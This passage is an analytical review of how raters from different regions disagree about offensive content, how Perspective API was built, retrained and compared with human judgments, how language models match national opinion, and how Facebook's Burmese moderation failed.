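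People who shared a region or a moral profile still agreed little with one another. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement within regions ranged from 0.09 to 0.14. Agreement between a region's participants and everyone else ranged from 0.09 to 0.11. Within moral clusters, it ranged from 0.07 to 0.18. A developer who hired raters from a single region would still have to decide how to handle their disagreements.

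### Posts that divide countries

Regional majorities diverged most on comments that mentioned a social group, such as Muslims or transgender people. The splits did not always separate the West from the rest of the world. One comment complained about transgender athletes and students and blamed feminism. Davani and colleagues report that majorities in North America, Oceania, Latin America and the Arab countries found it offensive, but majorities in Western Europe and the other three regions did not. North America and Western Europe disagreed about this comment even though their average ratings did not differ significantly.

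Some of these splits could be due to chance, because as few as three people from a region may have rated a comment. If 40% of the people in a region find a comment offensive, the majority of a three-person panel will find it offensive 35% of the time.

Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, measured how much disagreement comes from using small panels. For their dataset, CREHate, five people from each of Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States labelled each of 1,580 English posts as hateful or not, after reading a definition and examples. The majorities in all five countries agreed on only 56.2% of the posts. Two panels from the same population would also disagree sometimes, so the researchers repeatedly drew two random panels of five from each post's 25 votes, ignoring nationality. These random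 panels agreed 81% of the time, while panels from two different countries agreed 78.8% of the time on average. Nationality added only about two percentage points to the 19% disagreement between random panels.

Some pairs of countries differed by much more than that. Singapore and South Africa agreed on only 74.0% of the posts, far below what random panels would produce, while Australia and Britain agreed on 83.7%. Countries agreed on 80.5% of the posts from an older, largely American dataset, but on only 76.2% of those the researchers had collected from the other four countries by searching for words considered hateful there. The 21-country survey used only existing English-language collections, so it may understate how much regions disagree about local content.

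Some of this disagreement has causes other than differing norms. Two of the researchers read 400 disputed posts and judged that sarcasm was the most common cause, followed by raters' personal bias on divisive topics. Some posts required background knowledge that outsiders lacked. A rater who misses the sarcasm in a post may well share the norms of one who recognizes it. These causes are the researchers' interpretations, not the raters' own explanations.

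Local raters can also miss harm that a local minority would notice. One Singaporean post called the attitude of Malays "sickening". Majorities of both the Australian and British raters labelled it hateful, but most Singaporean raters did not. Malays are a minority in Singapore, and the dataset lists every Singaporean rater only as Asian, so it doesn't show whether any were Malay. In an earlier version of the paper, *CREHate* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2023), the researchers also trained classifiers to predict each country's labels.

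Projects can also deal with small panels by hiring more people, though this costs more. For *DICES Dataset* (2023), Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues collected 60 to 70 ratings for each of 990 chatbot conversations, where most projects collect three to five. The people talking to the chatbot had tried to provoke it into saying something unsafe. The 173 raters lived in India and the United States. Saakyan and colleagues estimate that a majority of the Indian raters would find 23% of the conversations unsafe, while a majority of the Americans would find 13% unsafe. In a second set, 104 Americans each rated the same 350 conversations. Racial groups differed in how much their members agreed with one another, but which group agreed most depended on the measure.

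### Eight datasets compared

Saakyan and colleagues combined this evidence with other datasets to test whether culture predicts safety ratings once age, gender and ethnicity are known. Only eight datasets recorded enough about their raters. Three were the 21-country survey (which they call D3), CREHate and the larger DICES set. Of the other five, DIVE and CulturalFrames cover AI-generated images, PRISM covers chatbot conversations, NLPositionality covers hate speech, and Severity covers how upsetting people find different kinds of harmful content.

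They assigned raters to cultural zones using the Inglehart-Welzel map, which places countries according to their people's answers to the World Values Survey. For ratings on a scale, their model was:

rating = overall average + effects of demographics + effect of cultural zone + rater's own tendency + item's own tendency + remainder

Including the zone significantly improved the model's fit in six of the eight datasets. The table below shows how much this reduced the differences between raters that demographics had left unexplained. It also shows the share of items that were culturally sensitive, meaning that probably only one group of countries would judge them unsafe.

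| Dataset | Reduction in unexplained differences between raters | Culturally sensitive items | Under a stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIVE | None | 13.9% | 5.6% |
| CulturalFrames | 18.5% | Not measured | Not measured |
| PRISM | 1.1% | Not measured | Not measured |
| DICES | 6.5% | 13.1% | 7.5% |
| NLPositionality | 2.1% (not significant) | 11.1% (1 of 9 items) | 0% |
| D3 | 4.8% | 10.9% | 3.4% |
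| CREHate | 1.1% | 11.1% | 2.6% |
| Severity | 3.2% | 3.0% (2 of 66 items) | 1.5% |

The large effect of culture in CulturalFrames is hard to interpret because raters from each culture judged different images, so some of the effect may come from the images rather than the raters. In the other five datasets with a significant effect, accounting for culture reduced the unexplained differences by 1% to 7%.

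The two exceptions have plausible explanations. In NLPositionality, 97% of the raters came from a single zone. DIVE's raters all lived in Britain or the United States, although many were born elsewhere. Their zone of birth predicted their ratings but no longer did once the model included demographics, probably because ethnicity and country of birth overlap heavily among immigrants.

Culture clearly changed the effect of demographics only in the 21-country survey. Women rated comments 0.26 points more offensive than men did in English-speaking countries, but 0.28 points less offensive in the Confucian zone. The unusual Chinese sample may partly explain this difference, because Chinese participants gave very low ratings and 62.5% of them were women, compared with only 30% of Japanese participants.

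### Scoring an item's cultural sensitivity

An average effect doesn't show a developer which labels would change with different raters, so Saakyan and colleagues calculated a score for every item in each of their four broad groups of countries (traditional or secular, survival or self-expression).

The calculation starts with the unknown share of a group's members, *θ*, who would find the item unsafe. Before seeing any votes, the researchers treat every value of *θ* from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. If *k* of the group's *n* raters say "unsafe", the updated distribution of *θ* is Beta(1 + *k*, 1 + *n* − *k*). From this they calculate *H*, the probability that *θ* is above one half, or in other words that a majority of the group would find the item unsafe. The sensitivity score for group *q* is:

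*S*(*q*) = *H*(*q*) × the product of (1 − *H*) for all the other groups

A group is included only if it has at least three votes and its raters are not all of the same gender or all in the same age group. In two of the six datasets scored, they must also not all be of the same ethnicity. The score estimates the probability that group *q* alone would find the item unsafe. An item counts as culturally sensitive if one group's score is above 0.5.

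One comment told the Roman Catholic Church to wise up. None of the 8 raters in the secular, self-expression group called it harmful, so that group's *H* is (1/2)⁹, or about 0.002. All 5 raters in the traditional, self-expression group called it harmful, so their group's *H* is 1 − (1/2)⁶, or about 0.984. If only these two groups count, the second group's score is 0.984 × (1 − 0.002), or about 0.98. Of the 4,453 comments that the researchers could score in the 21-country survey, only about three scored above 0.95.

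The threshold of 0.5 is much easier to reach. If two of three raters in one group find an item unsafe and none of three in another group do, the score is 0.69 × 0.94, or 0.64. Chance can easily produce such votes. Suppose exactly a third of the people in each of two groups find an item unsafe, so the groups do not differ. With three votes per group, the method would still mark the item as culturally sensitive 19% of the time at a threshold of 0.5, but only 2% of the time at 0.7. Larger panels make such false positives rarer, unless opinion is close to evenly split.

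Some of the roughly 10% of items the researchers found are therefore probably noise. Randomly regrouping the raters, as in Lee and colleagues' test with random panels, would show how many. The result at the stricter threshold of 0.7, which lowers the average from 10.5% to 3.4%, is more convincing. For DICES, which has about 50 usable ratings per conversation, the figure is still 7.5% at that threshold, although people wrote its conversations to cause trouble.

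The definition of "culturally sensitive" also leaves out comments that two groups find unsafe and two do not, and comments that only one group would allow. The figures could therefore be too low as a measure of all disagreement between groups, even if they are too high for the type they count.

The group with traditional, survival values was usually the one that objected. In the 21-country survey, only that group found 289 of the 485 sensitive comments unsafe, and in DICES, only the Indian raters objected in 107 of the 130 cases. But 126 comments in the survey drew objections only from the secular, self-expression group, which includes many Western countries, so a pool without Western raters would have missed them.

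### English speakers and national averages

None of these datasets has a representative sample of any country. The 21-country survey accepted only people who said they read and wrote English very well. In Egypt or Vietnam, such people are probably better educated and more familiar with American media than most people there. If so, their judgments may also be closer to American ones, and the survey would understate regional differences.

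Problems with English could have the opposite effect. Participants in North America, Oceania and Western Europe chose "I do not understand this message" for about 6% of comments, compared with 2% to 4% elsewhere. People in China and Ghana probably didn't understand American internet comments better than Americans did. They may have been less willing to admit confusion, in which case some of their ratings were guesses. Davani and colleagues removed the "I do not understand" answers before comparing regions, but they could not remove guesses.

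The attention check may have excluded some people for their opinions. Participants had to mark five sentences as not offensive at all, and a single wrong answer disqualified them. One sentence mentioned a rebuttal by Iran's ambassador to the UN. Most people would find it harmless, but someone with strong feelings about Iran might find it offensive, and the researchers would then have removed that person as careless.

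Country is also a crude substitute for culture. Saakyan and colleagues' model grouped the five countries in the CREHate dataset into only two zones. It apparently put Singapore and South Africa in the same zone, although no other pair of countries disagreed more often. Zone alone had no significant effect in this dataset, but the four value groups did when the researchers used them instead.

People from the same country can disagree about what is sensitive there. For *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a set of country-specific tests for chatbots, two native speakers from each country rated how culturally sensitive each item was. Their average agreement was 0.50, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With only two raters, a developer can't tell which one is closer to general opinion.

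Davani and colleagues warn that a group's readiness to call content offensive does not mean that moderation rules should differ for that group. They also do not consider any group's labels more correct than another's.

### How a small average difference changes many decisions

Geography explains about 1% to 4% of the variance in the 21-country survey, yet groups of countries appear to reach opposite verdicts on 3% to 11% of its comments. These figures are compatible, partly because a majority vote can turn a small difference between groups into opposite verdicts.

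Majorities in two regions can disagree about whether a comment is unsafe even if the difference between the regions accounts for only 3.6% of the variance in reactions, the sum of Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues' country and region shares. Suppose that the regions are equally large, that reactions in each follow a normal distribution, and that people call the comment unsafe when their reaction passes a certain threshold. The regional averages are then 0.39 standard deviations apart. If the threshold is halfway between them, 42% of people in one region and 58% in the other call the comment unsafe.

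How often the two majorities disagree depends on how many comments are close to the line between harmless and offensive. If the severity of comments varies around that line with the same standard deviation as people's reactions, the majorities disagree on 15% of comments. If the standard deviation of severity is three times as large, more comments are plainly harmless or plainly offensive, and the majorities disagree on 5%.

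Disagreements can also cancel out in the average. The equation above gives each cultural zone a single effect, its general tendency to rate items high or low. If people in one region were offended by blasphemy but not by swearing, and people in another by swearing but not by blasphemy, their average ratings could be identical. The model would then attribute none of the variance to region and leave these differences in the unexplained remainder, even though the two regions disagreed about every comment. Similarly, in the datasets, raters in the secular, self-expression group saw no harm in the comment about the Catholic Church, but most of them objected to the one praising Uganda for fighting homosexuality.

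A developer can adapt a filter to a region where people are stricter about everything by lowering the threshold and keeping the same model. But if people in the region are strict about different things, no threshold will work, and the developer needs labels or rules that reflect what they object to.

Because the average difference is small, a user's country poorly predicts what that user will find offensive, and replacing all the raters would leave most labels unchanged. But on a culturally sensitive item, a filter that follows a majority other than the local one goes against local opinion throughout the region, and will probably do the same with similar posts. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues found that Perspective API's scores matched some regions' votes better than others.

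Researchers chose many of these items because they were likely to be contentious, whereas most of what people post is harmless by anyone's standard, so a platform shouldn't expect one in ten of its posts to be culturally sensitive. The rates are more informative about borderline posts, which a filter is most likely to get wrong.

### Language models as substitutes for raters

If only a minority of items need raters from several regions, a developer could save money by having a language model predict what those raters would say. Saakyan and colleagues tried this with items from D3, CREHate and DICES. They trained DeBERTa-Large and Gemma-3-4B on existing ratings and used them to predict whether a majority in each of the four groups would find new items unsafe. They also gave Gemini-3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano a description of each group's values and prompted them to answer as its members would.

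The researchers compared the models' F1 scores with those of a trivial rule that labels everything unsafe. F1 combines the share of unsafe items a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. The models beat the rule on CREHate and DICES but not consistently on the 21-country survey, the only one of the three with votes from all four groups. For two of those groups, every model did about as well as the rule or worse. The rule is harder to beat than it sounds, since it scores 0.67 when half the items are unsafe. But a developer can't replace regional raters with a model that barely improves on it. All four models were small or designed to be cheap, so the strongest models of late 2026 might do better.

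A less ambitious use is to have a model pick out the items that people from several regions should review. To test this, the researchers combined the 485 culturally sensitive comments from the 21-country survey with 485 that every group considered safe. After training on part of this set, Gemma scored 0.72 at distinguishing the two and DeBERTa 0.71, compared with 0.67 for a rule that labels every comment sensitive. Only Gemma's improvement was statistically significant. Both models were noticeably better at separating comments that every group considered safe from those every group considered unsafe.

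In practice, perhaps one item in ten or fewer would be sensitive, instead of one in two, so a larger share of the model's warnings would be false alarms. Models trained on comments from the 21-country survey also failed to pick out sensitive items in CREHate or DICES, so a developer who wanted to use this method on a new kind of content would first have to collect labels for it from several regions.

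## Whose judgments existing filters reproduce

When regions disagree about a post, a filter with a single standard can match only some of them. The best documented example is Perspective API, a free tool for scoring comments that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. According to Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI*, more than 1,000 partners have used it, in 18 languages and almost two billion times a day. Researchers who compared its scores with human judgments have reached conflicting conclusions about whose views the scores resemble.

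### How Jigsaw built Perspective API

The project grew out of a meeting with women targeted by Gamergate, an online harassment campaign, as Rieder and Skop (2021) recount in *The fabrics of machine moderation*. Jigsaw's staff concluded that abuse drives people out of conversations and built this idea into their definition of toxicity. Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion.

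The annotators' instructions used a different definition, under which a comment was toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, "or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion". In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, a review of 241 papers about or using the tool, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out that the public definition requires both conditions, while the instructions require only one. Annotators following the instructions would therefore label a crude joke toxic even if nobody would leave over it, which the public definition would not support.

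Annotators also had to predict how "a user" would react, but the instructions didn't specify which user. Reactions vary a good deal, and toxic content apparently keeps some people reading: Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing it from social media feeds reduced the time people spent on them.

Workers on CrowdFlower, a crowdwork platform, rated comments on a four-point scale from "not toxic" to "very toxic". At least ten people rated each comment without seeing the rest of the conversation, and Jigsaw combined their answers into one label. In a blog post, Robert Munro (2017) of CrowdFlower discussed the annotators of one public collection of over 100,000 Wikipedia comments. These annotators were 65% male and skewed towards non-native speakers of English.

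These annotators had to pass a ten-question quiz, and one in ten of their later questions also had a known answer. Munro describes this as quality control, but it also removes people whose standards differ from those of whoever wrote the answers, so the remaining labels partly reflect the developers' judgment.

Munro noted that anyone could compare these annotators by gender, age, education and first language, but he did not mention country. Even less is public about the filter that Jigsaw ran. Rieder and Skop could not fully establish what its training data contained, and Hartmann and colleagues found no documentation of its annotators' demographics. According to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*, when Jigsaw released individual ratings from another collection, Civil Comments, it suggested that weighting annotators by expertise or background might improve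 accuracy, but left this to future work.

The origin of the norm is much clearer for a separate group of Perspective's models. The *New York Times* shared 16 million moderated comments with Jigsaw, which trained models to predict, among other things, whether the newspaper's moderators would reject a comment. Other news outlets then used the rejection score to promote good discussion, so they judged their readers' comments by a standard the *Times* had developed for its own.

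Jigsaw describes a Perspective score as the likelihood that a reader would perceive a comment as toxic, but it normalised the scores on a dataset in which half the comments were toxic. If a score of 0.7 is accurate for that dataset, a comment with that score has an 11% chance of being toxic on a site where only 5% of comments are toxic. The score also doesn't mean that 70% of people in any particular country would object, although it is easy to misread as a measure of public opinion.

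### Retraining and closure

Jigsaw retrained Perspective over the years and announced some updates in an online group, but told users that it could not announce all of them. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023), Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues used RealToxicityPrompts to see how much the scores had changed. This benchmark contains about 100,000 sentence openings, which researchers use to test whether a language model will continue them with toxic text. Its creators had scored the openings with Perspective by September 2020, and Pozzobon and colleagues scored them again in February 2023.

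The number of openings scoring above 0.5, the benchmark's threshold for toxicity, fell from 21,744 to 11,676. That is a 46% decrease, although the researchers report 49% and Hartmann and colleagues repeat their figure. About 10,000 openings changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed the other way.

Retraining can help a filter keep up with new slang and correct known errors. But outsiders couldn't tell whether the scores had fallen because Jigsaw had used different annotators, different comments or a different model. They also couldn't keep using an old version. HELM, a widely used set of benchmarks, was only about six months old when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the outputs of 37 language models in it. The toxicity results changed for 13 of the models, and one OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd place even though its outputs were the same.

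Perspective will close on 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* offers no direct help with moving to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million snippets from 77 datasets. After the closure, researchers can still ask people in a new country to judge those snippets and compare their judgments with the scores. They won't be able to make that comparison for new local posts unless Jigsaw releases the models, which Hartmann and colleagues have asked it to do.

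### How the scores spread into language models

Of the 241 papers in the review, 18 were critiques of Perspective. The other 223 used it in four ways:

| Use | Papers |
|---|---|
| As a system to compare with other toxicity or hate speech detectors | 83 |
| To evaluate language models' outputs or probe them for failures | 61 |
| To measure toxicity in online discussion | 50 |
| To filter text for training language models | 29 |

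Google and DeepMind have reported removing text from their training data when Perspective flagged it. Researchers have also used Perspective's scores as labels to train new classifiers, then judged those classifiers by how well they agreed with Perspective, so no human needs to have looked at the new data.

An error can persist through all of these steps. Suppose Perspective flags 30% of harmless sentences in a certain dialect but only 5% of harmless sentences in standard English. A developer who drops flagged text loses 30% of the harmless dialect writing. The developer then uses Perspective to compare two equally harmless chatbots, one of which replies in the dialect. Perspective flags 30% of that chatbot's replies and 5% of the other's, so the developer chooses the one that avoids the dialect. A new classifier trained on Perspective's labels would learn to flag the dialect too, and it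 would score well on any benchmark that Perspective had labelled. The developer would discover the mistake only by asking people who know the dialect.

Perspective does overflag African-American English, so this is more than a theoretical risk. However, Hartmann and colleagues support their account of the loop with qualitative evidence and a literature search. They did not measure how much of Perspective's standard ended up in any particular chatbot. The figure of 29 also counts papers on filtering, not commercial models.

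### Whose judgments Perspective matches

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues compared Perspective's scores with each region's majority votes in their 21-country survey. The scores correlated most strongly with votes in Latin America and the Arab countries, and least with votes in Oceania and the Sinosphere. They were particularly concerned about the low correlation with North American votes, because they assumed North American websites were the main users of the English model.

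They also compared the votes with the comments' original labels from Jigsaw's public datasets. These correlations were weaker, and again lowest for Oceania and the Sinosphere. The correlations may be weaker partly because so many of the chosen comments had middling scores, and a narrow range of labels tends to lower correlations.

Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *NLPositionality*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that datasets and models mostly align with Western, white, college-educated and younger people. They asked 484 volunteers to judge 300 examples from Dynahate, an English hate speech dataset. They averaged the answers within each demographic group and correlated the averages with Dynahate's labels and with the outputs of four models, including Perspective and OpenAI's GPT-4. They also based their conclusion on a second task about socially acceptable behaviour.

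The table below shows their hate speech results according to where the volunteers had lived longest:

| Cultural zone | Labels collected | Correlation with Dynahate | With Perspective | With GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-speaking | 4,025 | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Protestant Europe | 387 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| African-Islamic | 234 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Catholic Europe | 183 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
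| Confucian | 154 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| Orthodox Europe | 139 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| West and South Asia | 116 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Latin America | 65 | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Baltic | 54 | 0.38 | −0.08 | 0.46 |

Dynahate fits the general conclusion well. Most of its annotators were white, young, British and native speakers of English, and its labels correlate much more strongly with judgments from the English-speaking zone than with those from any other zone.

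Perspective's toxicity scores do not clearly favor the judgments of English speakers or white people. The scores correlate only slightly better with ratings from the English-speaking zone than with those from Protestant Europe and the African-Islamic zone. The correlation is 0.33 for native English speakers and 0.32 for non-native speakers, and it is 0.34 for both men and women. The survey asked only people in the United States about ethnicity, and white participants' ratings had the lowest correlation with Perspective of any ethnic group, which Santy and colleagues call unexpected. College-educated participants did match Perspective somewhat better than people with other levels of education.

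None of these groups matches Perspective closely, and disagreement within groups limits how closely any filter could match them. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) found that participants disagreed in some way about the toxicity of 85% of comments.

### Why the two studies differ

The two studies' results for Perspective differ less than you would expect from their summaries. They still differ for Latin America, which has the best match in one study and nearly the worst in the other, and to some extent for East Asia.

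Some of this could come from the tasks. Perspective predicts toxicity, but Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues asked about offensiveness, and Santy and colleagues asked about hate speech. The texts also differed, since Dynahate's annotators deliberately wrote hard-to-detect examples of implicit hate, whereas the 21-country survey used ordinary online comments from Jigsaw's collections. A filter might match one region's judgments on swearing and another's on veiled prejudice. Because users couldn't choose a version of Perspective, the two teams may also have tested different models.

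The uneven sample in NLPositionality is probably more important. Saakyan and colleagues' figure of 97% from a single cultural zone seems to describe only the raters they could analyse. They needed raters' demographics, and requiring ethnicity would have excluded nearly everyone outside the United States. In the full hate speech data, about 75% of the labels came from the English-speaking zone.

Even at 75%, the imbalance distorts the comparison. The English-speaking zone supplied an average of 13 labels per example, while most other zones supplied fewer than one. Averaging many people's answers removes much of their individual variation, so a large group's average correlates better with almost anything. If a single rater's answers correlate with the filter at *r*, and any two raters' answers correlate with each other at *a*, the average of *k* raters correlates with the filter at:

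*r* × √(*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*a*))

In the English-speaking zone, agreement between raters was about 0.4. With *k* = 13, the formula multiplies *r* by 1.5, so Perspective's correlation of 0.33 with that zone corresponds to about 0.22 for a single rater. The figures for the African-Islamic and Confucian zones, 0.29 and 0.28, come mostly from single raters, so they need little correction. By this estimate, Perspective agrees with individuals in those zones at least as well as with individuals in the English-speaking zone, though the smaller samples make the comparison uncertain.

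The disagreement about Latin America is even less certain. If each of the 65 Latin American labels was for a different example, the 95% confidence interval around the correlation of 0.10 runs from about −0.15 to 0.34, so the true correlation could be zero or as high as the one for the English-speaking zone. The 21-country survey compares regions more fairly because people from every region rated every comment.

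After judging each example, the volunteers in NLPositionality also saw how an AI system and other people from their country had answered. Some may have adjusted their later answers to match.

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues suggest that the 21-country result arises because Perspective gives fairly high scores, and so matches regions where people readily call comments offensive. The correlations fit this explanation, as they were best in the two regions with the highest average ratings and worst in the two with the lowest. A uniform difference in strictness would not affect a correlation between scores, but it can when each region's ratings become a yes-or-no vote.

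Suppose Perspective's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with how offensive people find comments in each of two regions, but the majority objects to 40% of comments in one region and 10% in the other. If scores and reactions follow normal distributions, Perspective's correlations with the majority votes are 0.39 and 0.29. The filter appears to match the stricter region better, even though it ranks comments equally well for both. The real differences in strictness were probably smaller, so they may explain only part of the result. Researchers could check by taking the same share of comments from each region, such as the fifth that people there found most offensive, and comparing those with the comments Perspective scored highest.

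The researchers also suggest that Perspective learned from people in the Global South, because crowdwork platforms recruit heavily there. Munro's description of the Wikipedia annotators is compatible with this, but non-native speakers of English live in Germany and Japan as well as Egypt and Brazil. Without knowing which countries the annotators came from, nobody can distinguish this explanation from the one about strictness.

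Individual values made a small difference too. For every extra point a participant scored on Care in the moral questionnaire, agreement with Perspective rose by 0.027.

### Chatbots and national opinion

Outsiders know little about the people who label safety and preference data for commercial chatbots, since several large developers have refused even to name the annotation services they use. Research datasets such as DICES can give more detail about where their raters live, but they don't show who labelled the data for any commercial product.

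Hartmann and colleagues note that OpenAI offers its moderation service under a name that always points to the latest version, so the model behind it can change, as Perspective's did. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, two guard models that anyone can download, judge content against a written policy they are given, so their standard comes only partly from their annotators.

Some researchers instead compare chatbots' answers with public opinion. In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) used 144 questions from the World Values Survey, which covers subjects such as politics, religion and ethics in 66 countries and regions. They had eight models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, give a percentage for each possible answer, and compared these percentages with the survey results.

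The alignment score is 1 when the two sets of percentages are identical. It falls as more people would have to change their answers, or change them by more steps, to make the percentages match. If everyone in a country chose the first of four options and the model put 100% on the second, the score would be 1 − 1/3, or 0.67.

GPT-5 had the highest average across countries, at 0.86. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, was closest to the United States (0.897) and Chile (0.895), and furthest from Egypt (0.786) and Myanmar (0.788). It was not especially close to China. Moving a third of respondents one step on a four-point scale would produce a gap about as large as the one between DeepSeek-R1's scores for the United States and Egypt.

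The researchers suspect that the models reflect the large amount of English and Spanish text online, although this doesn't explain why DeepSeek-R1 also scored well for Mongolia and Slovakia. Annotators are another possible source, but the results changed with the language of the questions even though the annotators stayed the same. With questions in Chinese, the models' average alignment with Chinese opinion rose from 0.812 to 0.837. Switching to a country's language improved alignment in more than 82% of the cases tested, though GPT-5 moved very slightly further from German opinion when it answered in German.

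Matching a country's opinions is different from matching its judgments of harm. Someone who disapproves of a religion may still want an insult to its followers removed, and someone who approves of it may want the insult left up to protect free speech. For example, DeepSeek-R1 was furthest from Egyptian opinion, yet Perspective's scores matched votes in the Arab countries, including Egypt, better than votes in most other regions.

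In Santy and colleagues' task about everyday behaviour, GPT-4's answers correlated at 0.67 with the judgments of people from Orthodox Europe, close to the 0.74 for the English-speaking zone. For hate speech, the correlations were 0.13 and 0.41. The Orthodox European sample for hate speech was small, but a developer would be unwise to assume that a chatbot whose answers match a country's moral views will also identify what people there consider hateful.

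### Separating annotators from other causes

A filter can match one group's judgments without having learned them from annotators in that group, because the choice of training comments can produce a bias even when the labels are sound. Early versions of Perspective gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* explains that Jigsaw had checked the annotators' labels for accuracy. The bias arose because most training comments naming a race, religion or gender were toxic, so the model associated the names themselves with toxicity.

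Jigsaw addressed the problem without changing any annotator's label. As Rieder and Skop describe, it chose 51 identity terms and added Wikipedia articles containing them, which it assumed were harmless, until the terms were no more common in toxic text than in the data as a whole. This worked well for the terms on the list, which covered ethnicity, sexual orientation, age and disability but not social class.

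To show that a filter reproduces its annotators' norms, a developer would need to give the same comments and guidelines to pools of annotators from different regions, then train the same type of model on each pool's labels. If each filter matches the labels of new raters from its own region better than the other filters do, the difference probably comes from the annotators. The developer should also train filters on two pools from the same region, because any two sets of labels will differ somewhat by chance. The test used to select annotators should avoid disputed examples, because selecting people who answer them the same way would make the pools more alike.

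In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) used a similar design within the United States, giving the same comments to African American annotators, LGBTQ annotators and a control group in neither category. Many of the comments mentioned these groups. The researchers left ambiguous examples about the groups out of the entry test so that it would not impose a correct answer. Annotators' identity had a statistically significant effect on how they labeled identity-related content. The researchers then trained a model on each pool's labels to compare the scores.

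Even this experiment used Perspective to select comments. To limit the annotators' exposure to abuse, Goyal and colleagues drew only 30% of the comments from those Perspective scored above 0.6. If Perspective had given low scores to a type of insult that one group would recognise, those insults would have been grouped with the milder comments.

Goyal and colleagues also cite earlier research in which classifiers performed differently depending on the gender, first language, age or education of the people who labelled their training data. This suggests that the choice of annotators affects the finished model, but not necessarily because of their norms, because a group that labels more consistently also produces labels that are easier to predict.

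Lee and colleagues trained a classifier on each country's labels. This comes closer to the required test for regions, because annotators in all five countries labelled the same posts. But the panels were so small that some of the differences between the classifiers could reflect chance in which annotators happened to label which posts.

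## Documented failures and whether norms or language caused them

When a filter fails in public, outsiders rarely know who labelled its training data, so they have to infer the cause from the decision itself. One test is whether a fluent local person applying the same written rule would have decided differently. If so, the filter or reviewer probably misunderstood the content, which is a language failure. If not, and local people still object, the rule conflicts with local norms.

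Understaffing is a third cause, and it often leads to language failures. If a company employs nobody who reads a language, its mistakes in that language look like misunderstandings, but they result from a decision about spending. A company can also understand a post, know that it breaks a rule and leave it online. *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, by APC, an international network of digital rights groups, cites a 2020 *Wall Street Journal* investigation which found that Facebook (now Meta) had been reluctant to enforce its hate speech rules against several politicians from India's ruling party. A local reviewer would have decided differently there too, even though Facebook had not misread the posts.

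### Burmese hate speech on Facebook

Facebook's rules already banned most of the content that made the company notorious in Myanmar. *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (Stecklow, 2018) reported that Reuters had found more than 1,000 posts, comments and images attacking the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, and other Muslims. One post urged people to fight the Rohingya as Hitler fought the Jews, and was still online almost five years later. The rules prohibited "violent or dehumanising speech" about ethnic groups, so anyone who could read Burmese and applied them would have removed the post.

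Facebook had very few Burmese-speaking reviewers. In 2014 it had one, a contractor in Dublin, and a second started in early 2015. Reviewers in Manila also handled posts from Myanmar, but Stecklow reports that they worked in English and told the client when they didn't know the language. By June 2018, an outsourced team in Kuala Lumpur had about 60 reviewers for Myanmar's 18 million users, or about one for every 300,000.

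Reuters found that Facebook's translation tool turned a Burmese call to kill every "kalar", a slur for Muslims and people of South Asian origin, into "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar". One technical difficulty was that most people in Myanmar typed with Zawgyi, a font that stores Burmese characters differently from Unicode, the international standard. A filter could therefore receive the same word as two different sequences of character codes.

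The day after the Reuters report, Facebook admitted that it had been "too slow", according to NDTV's *Facebook says it was too slow to fight hate speech in Myanmar*. In November, Warofka (2018) announced in *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar* that the company had hired 99 native speakers as reviewers. It had acted on about 64,000 pieces of hate speech in the third quarter and had found 63% of them before any user reported them, up from 13% in late 2017. These percentages cover only the content Facebook acted on, so they don't show how much it missed.

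Better reviewers would not have prevented every failure, because Facebook's rules had gaps. Warofka also says that Facebook changed its rules to cover misinformation that could contribute to imminent violence, and was studying hateful posts that its policies still allowed. Language remained a problem, however. Global Witness' *New investigation shows Facebook approves ads containing hate speech inciting genocide* reports that Facebook later approved all eight test advertisements containing real examples of Burmese hate speech. If its checks had caught half of such advertisements, and each test was independent, the chance of missing all eight would have been 1 in 256.

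Facebook had also removed harmless posts. In 2017 it began removing posts that contained the anti-Muslim slur "kalar", according to Global Voices' *Facebook Bans Racist Word ‘Kalar’ in Myanmar, Triggers Collateral Censorship* (2017). The same syllables occur in the Burmese words for chickpea and chair. EFF's *Who Owns a Word?* describes a man whom Facebook suspended for a joke about eating bean soup while sitting in a chair. In Frontier Myanmar's *Facebook ‘ban’ of anti-Muslim slur sparks outcry*, another user said he could not post for 24 hours after writing that Facebook was deleting posts with the word in them.

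Whether norms or language caused the failure depends on which rule the imagined local person applies. Someone told to remove every post containing "kalar" would also have removed the posts about chickpeas. But Facebook's public position, which Allan set out the same year, was that whether a word is hate speech depends on context. By that standard, the chickpea removals were language failures. Posts that used "kalar" for people of Indian origin are harder to judge, because the word is also a traditional term for them and some users may have meant no insult.

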